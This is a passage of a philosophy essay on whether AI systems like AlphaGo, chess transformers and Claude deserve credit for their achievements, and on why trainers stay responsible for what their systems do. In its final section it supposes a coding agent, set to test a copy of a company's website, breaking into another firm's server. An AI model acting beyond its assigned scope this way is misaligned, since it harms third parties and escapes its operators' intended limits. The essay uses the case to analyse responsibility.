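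They also point out that manifestation doesn't seem to come in degrees. Either the vase's shattering manifests its fragility or it doesn't. Sosa has tried to explain degrees of credit by the reliability of the competence, but a chess player can deserve as much credit for beating a strong opponent as for beating a weak one, even though she is less likely to beat the strong one. If credit depends on manifestation, one success can manifest two competences without reducing the credit due to either.

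The strangers helped Aino find her way, but they didn't give her the ability to ask questions and follow directions, whereas AlphaGo's makers are responsible for it having any abilities at all. This difference doesn't matter, because a competence doesn't have to originate in its bearer. As we have already seen, a child's eyesight is her own even if a doctor gave it to her.

In 2025 Daniela Vacek proposed that we recognise collective and vicarious achievements. A collective achievement, such as a moon landing, belongs to a group whose members could not have managed it alone. This description fits DeepMind's team well, but extends less naturally to the players whose games AlphaGo learned from. Their skill contributed to the project's success, but they weren't trying to build anything and probably never heard of it. A vicarious achievement would be someone's because of what another did for them,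 much as the law can make an employer liable for an employee's mistake.

These ideas offer people a share in what AI systems accomplish, but they don't compete with Kieval's. If I have an achievement vicariously, somebody or something else must have done the thing in question, so the proposal leaves open what AlphaGo did. AlphaGo's makers also don't need a vicarious share of its moves, since they already get credit for making it. And a vicarious achievement need not manifest any competence of the person who has it. An investor in DeepMind might claim one without knowing how to train a network or play Go.

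### When a network outplays its trainers

Comparing skill levels shows that the skill that beat Lee did not belong to AlphaGo's makers. AlphaGo could beat him and they couldn't, and nobody can manifest a competence they lack. The comparison doesn't establish that the skill was AlphaGo's, or that its makers can claim little credit.

But we often credit makers who lack the relevant skill themselves. A violin maker may play badly, and a gymnast's coach may be unable to do a single somersault, yet we credit the maker with the violin's tone and the coach with an excellent training programme. Products normally surpass their makers, and are often meant to, but this doesn't show that the product has a skill. Karlan mentions that a fighter jet could outpace Usain Bolt over 400 metres, and a jet has no skill at running. A pupil's skill can also be her own even if she never surpasses her teacher. So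 the comparison shows little more than that the makers' own play can't explain the winning moves.

The skill might also come from other people whose performances the network learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a network that only imitates can outplay everyone it imitates. They trained transformers to predict moves in online chess games, limiting each model's training data to players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then estimated the models' ratings from games against Stockfish. At very low temperatures, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. The model limited to 1500 did not clearly surpass its players.

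Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a kind of majority vote. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most popular move is often better than the move a typical player would make. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the right move in some position, and the rest split evenly between three blunders. A model that has learned these proportions has the following chances of playing the right move.

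| Temperature | Chance of the right move | Chance of a blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Lowering the temperature helps only if the mistakes vary. If 40 per cent of players made the same blunder and only 20 per cent found the right move, a model at a low temperature would blunder almost every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the games of players rated up to 1500 weren't diverse enough for a lower temperature to help the third model.

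The players get causal credit for the improved model's wins, but the wins manifest a competence that none of them had. The model's skill does depend on theirs, since every move it makes is one that they would often make, and the vote works only if they are competent enough to favour good moves over any particular bad one. However, no player in the data could play at the model's level, and the players never voted. The network and the procedure that picks its moves combined their choices.

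AlphaGo's unexpected move needs a different explanation, because a vote among human experts would almost never choose a move that they make once in 10,000 times. The program's search preferred the move because of estimates the program had learned from self-play. A network can therefore surpass its sources by removing their errors or by finding something they would have missed, and in the second case the sources explain much less of its success.

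### The enzyme dispute

In *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (23 September 2026), Reuters reported Anthropic's claim about its own model. The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, how much of the work was Claude's. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

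The two claims are compatible, since Claude could have helped with a discovery that also depended on the group's work. To say more, we need to know what counts as making a discovery. Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* discusses the principle that a finding is a scientific discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field. This explains why the farmers who found pieces of China's Terracotta Army while digging a well didn't make a scientific discovery. Duede and Friedman reject the principle because of Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who discovered the first pulsar in 1967 as a second-year doctoral student. She noticed an odd pattern in a radio telescope's recordings but couldn't yet explain why it mattered.

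Duede and Friedman propose instead that a discovery is a success at revealing or bridging a gap in what we know. One of their examples is an AI system that found a new method for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. A language model wrote candidate programs, another program scored them, and the best ones went back to the model for improvement. This cycle was repeated about a million times. They credit the discovery to the whole system, but add that this doesn't mean an AI system could reasonably be awarded a prize.

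However, Bell Burnell did manifest a competence. She read the charts well enough to see something unusual, and she followed it up. She lacked only the wider competence to explain it. Duede and Friedman's account also needs a notion like competence. They say that a child who fell through a hole into Nero's buried palace didn't discover it, because falling through a hole isn't a success at revealing a gap. But the fall did reveal something, and the obvious reason not to credit the child with a success is that it happened by luck. Their account is easier to accept if we read it as requiring a competence suited to the particular gap, and that competence may be much narrower than expertise in the field.

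For the enzyme system, it then matters what the Copenhagen group's findings contained.

| What the group shared | What a correct answer from Claude would manifest | Who made the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| The main conclusion | Competence at understanding and restating findings | The group |
| A well-defined puzzle and most of the evidence | Competence at solving that puzzle | The group and Claude, for different parts |
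| Data in which nobody had noticed the system | Competence at finding it | Largely Claude, using the group's data |

The four years of work don't rule out the second possibility, any more than the strangers' directions rule out credit for Aino. Researchers could try to tell which description is right by giving Claude the same problem with some of the findings removed, starting afresh each time. If it reached the answer only when the findings already stated it, the discovery was the group's. They could also give the findings to biologists who don't know the answer. If most of them saw it at once, Claude had only a small step left to work out.

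If Claude solved part of the problem through a competence, Anthropic can take credit for making a model that does such things, even though its staff may have known little about these enzymes, just as AlphaGo's makers couldn't beat Lee. Anthropic gets no credit for the biology merely by owning the model, and its credit for Claude doesn't reduce the group's credit for four years of work.

Some of the rewards of science are limited, though. Usually only one group can claim to have been first, and a prize has a limited number of winners. Even an accurate announcement that emphasises Claude's part could therefore leave the Copenhagen group with less recognition. That would be a good reason to describe each contribution precisely, but it isn't evidence about how much Claude contributed.

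### Why trainers remain responsible

If AlphaGo's makers weren't responsible for its best moves, we might worry that nobody is responsible when a similar system does harm. AI ethicists call this a responsibility gap. A machine that learned its behaviour does something bad that nobody chose or foresaw, and there seems to be nobody to blame. Danaher and Nyholm describe the loss of human achievement through automation as the inverse of this problem, in which something good happens and no person can take credit for it.

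Crediting a system with a skill doesn't create a responsibility gap, however. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to look for security holes in a copy of the company's website. The staff forget to disconnect the test machine from the internet, and the agent breaks into another firm's server by a clever method that none of them could have devised. The break-in may well manifest the agent's competence. But the staff left the connection open, and they are responsible for that whether or not they could have predicted the method. Likewise, the owner of a clever sheepdog that learns to open gates is responsible for leaving it alone near a busy road.

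The difference arises because credit, in Sosa's sense, depends on competence, and responsibility often doesn't. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio note that people can be responsible for doing something badly or for forgetting to answer an important email, though neither manifests a competence. The staff in the example are responsible for an omission, which would be just as serious even if the agent got all the credit for the technique.

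Some harms may still be nobody's fault, if the trainers took every reasonable precaution and nobody could have foreseen the danger. But we would have the same difficulty if we denied the system had any skill. Recognising its skill usually makes the trainers more responsible, because a company that knows its agent is good at breaking into computers has more reason to check the connection.
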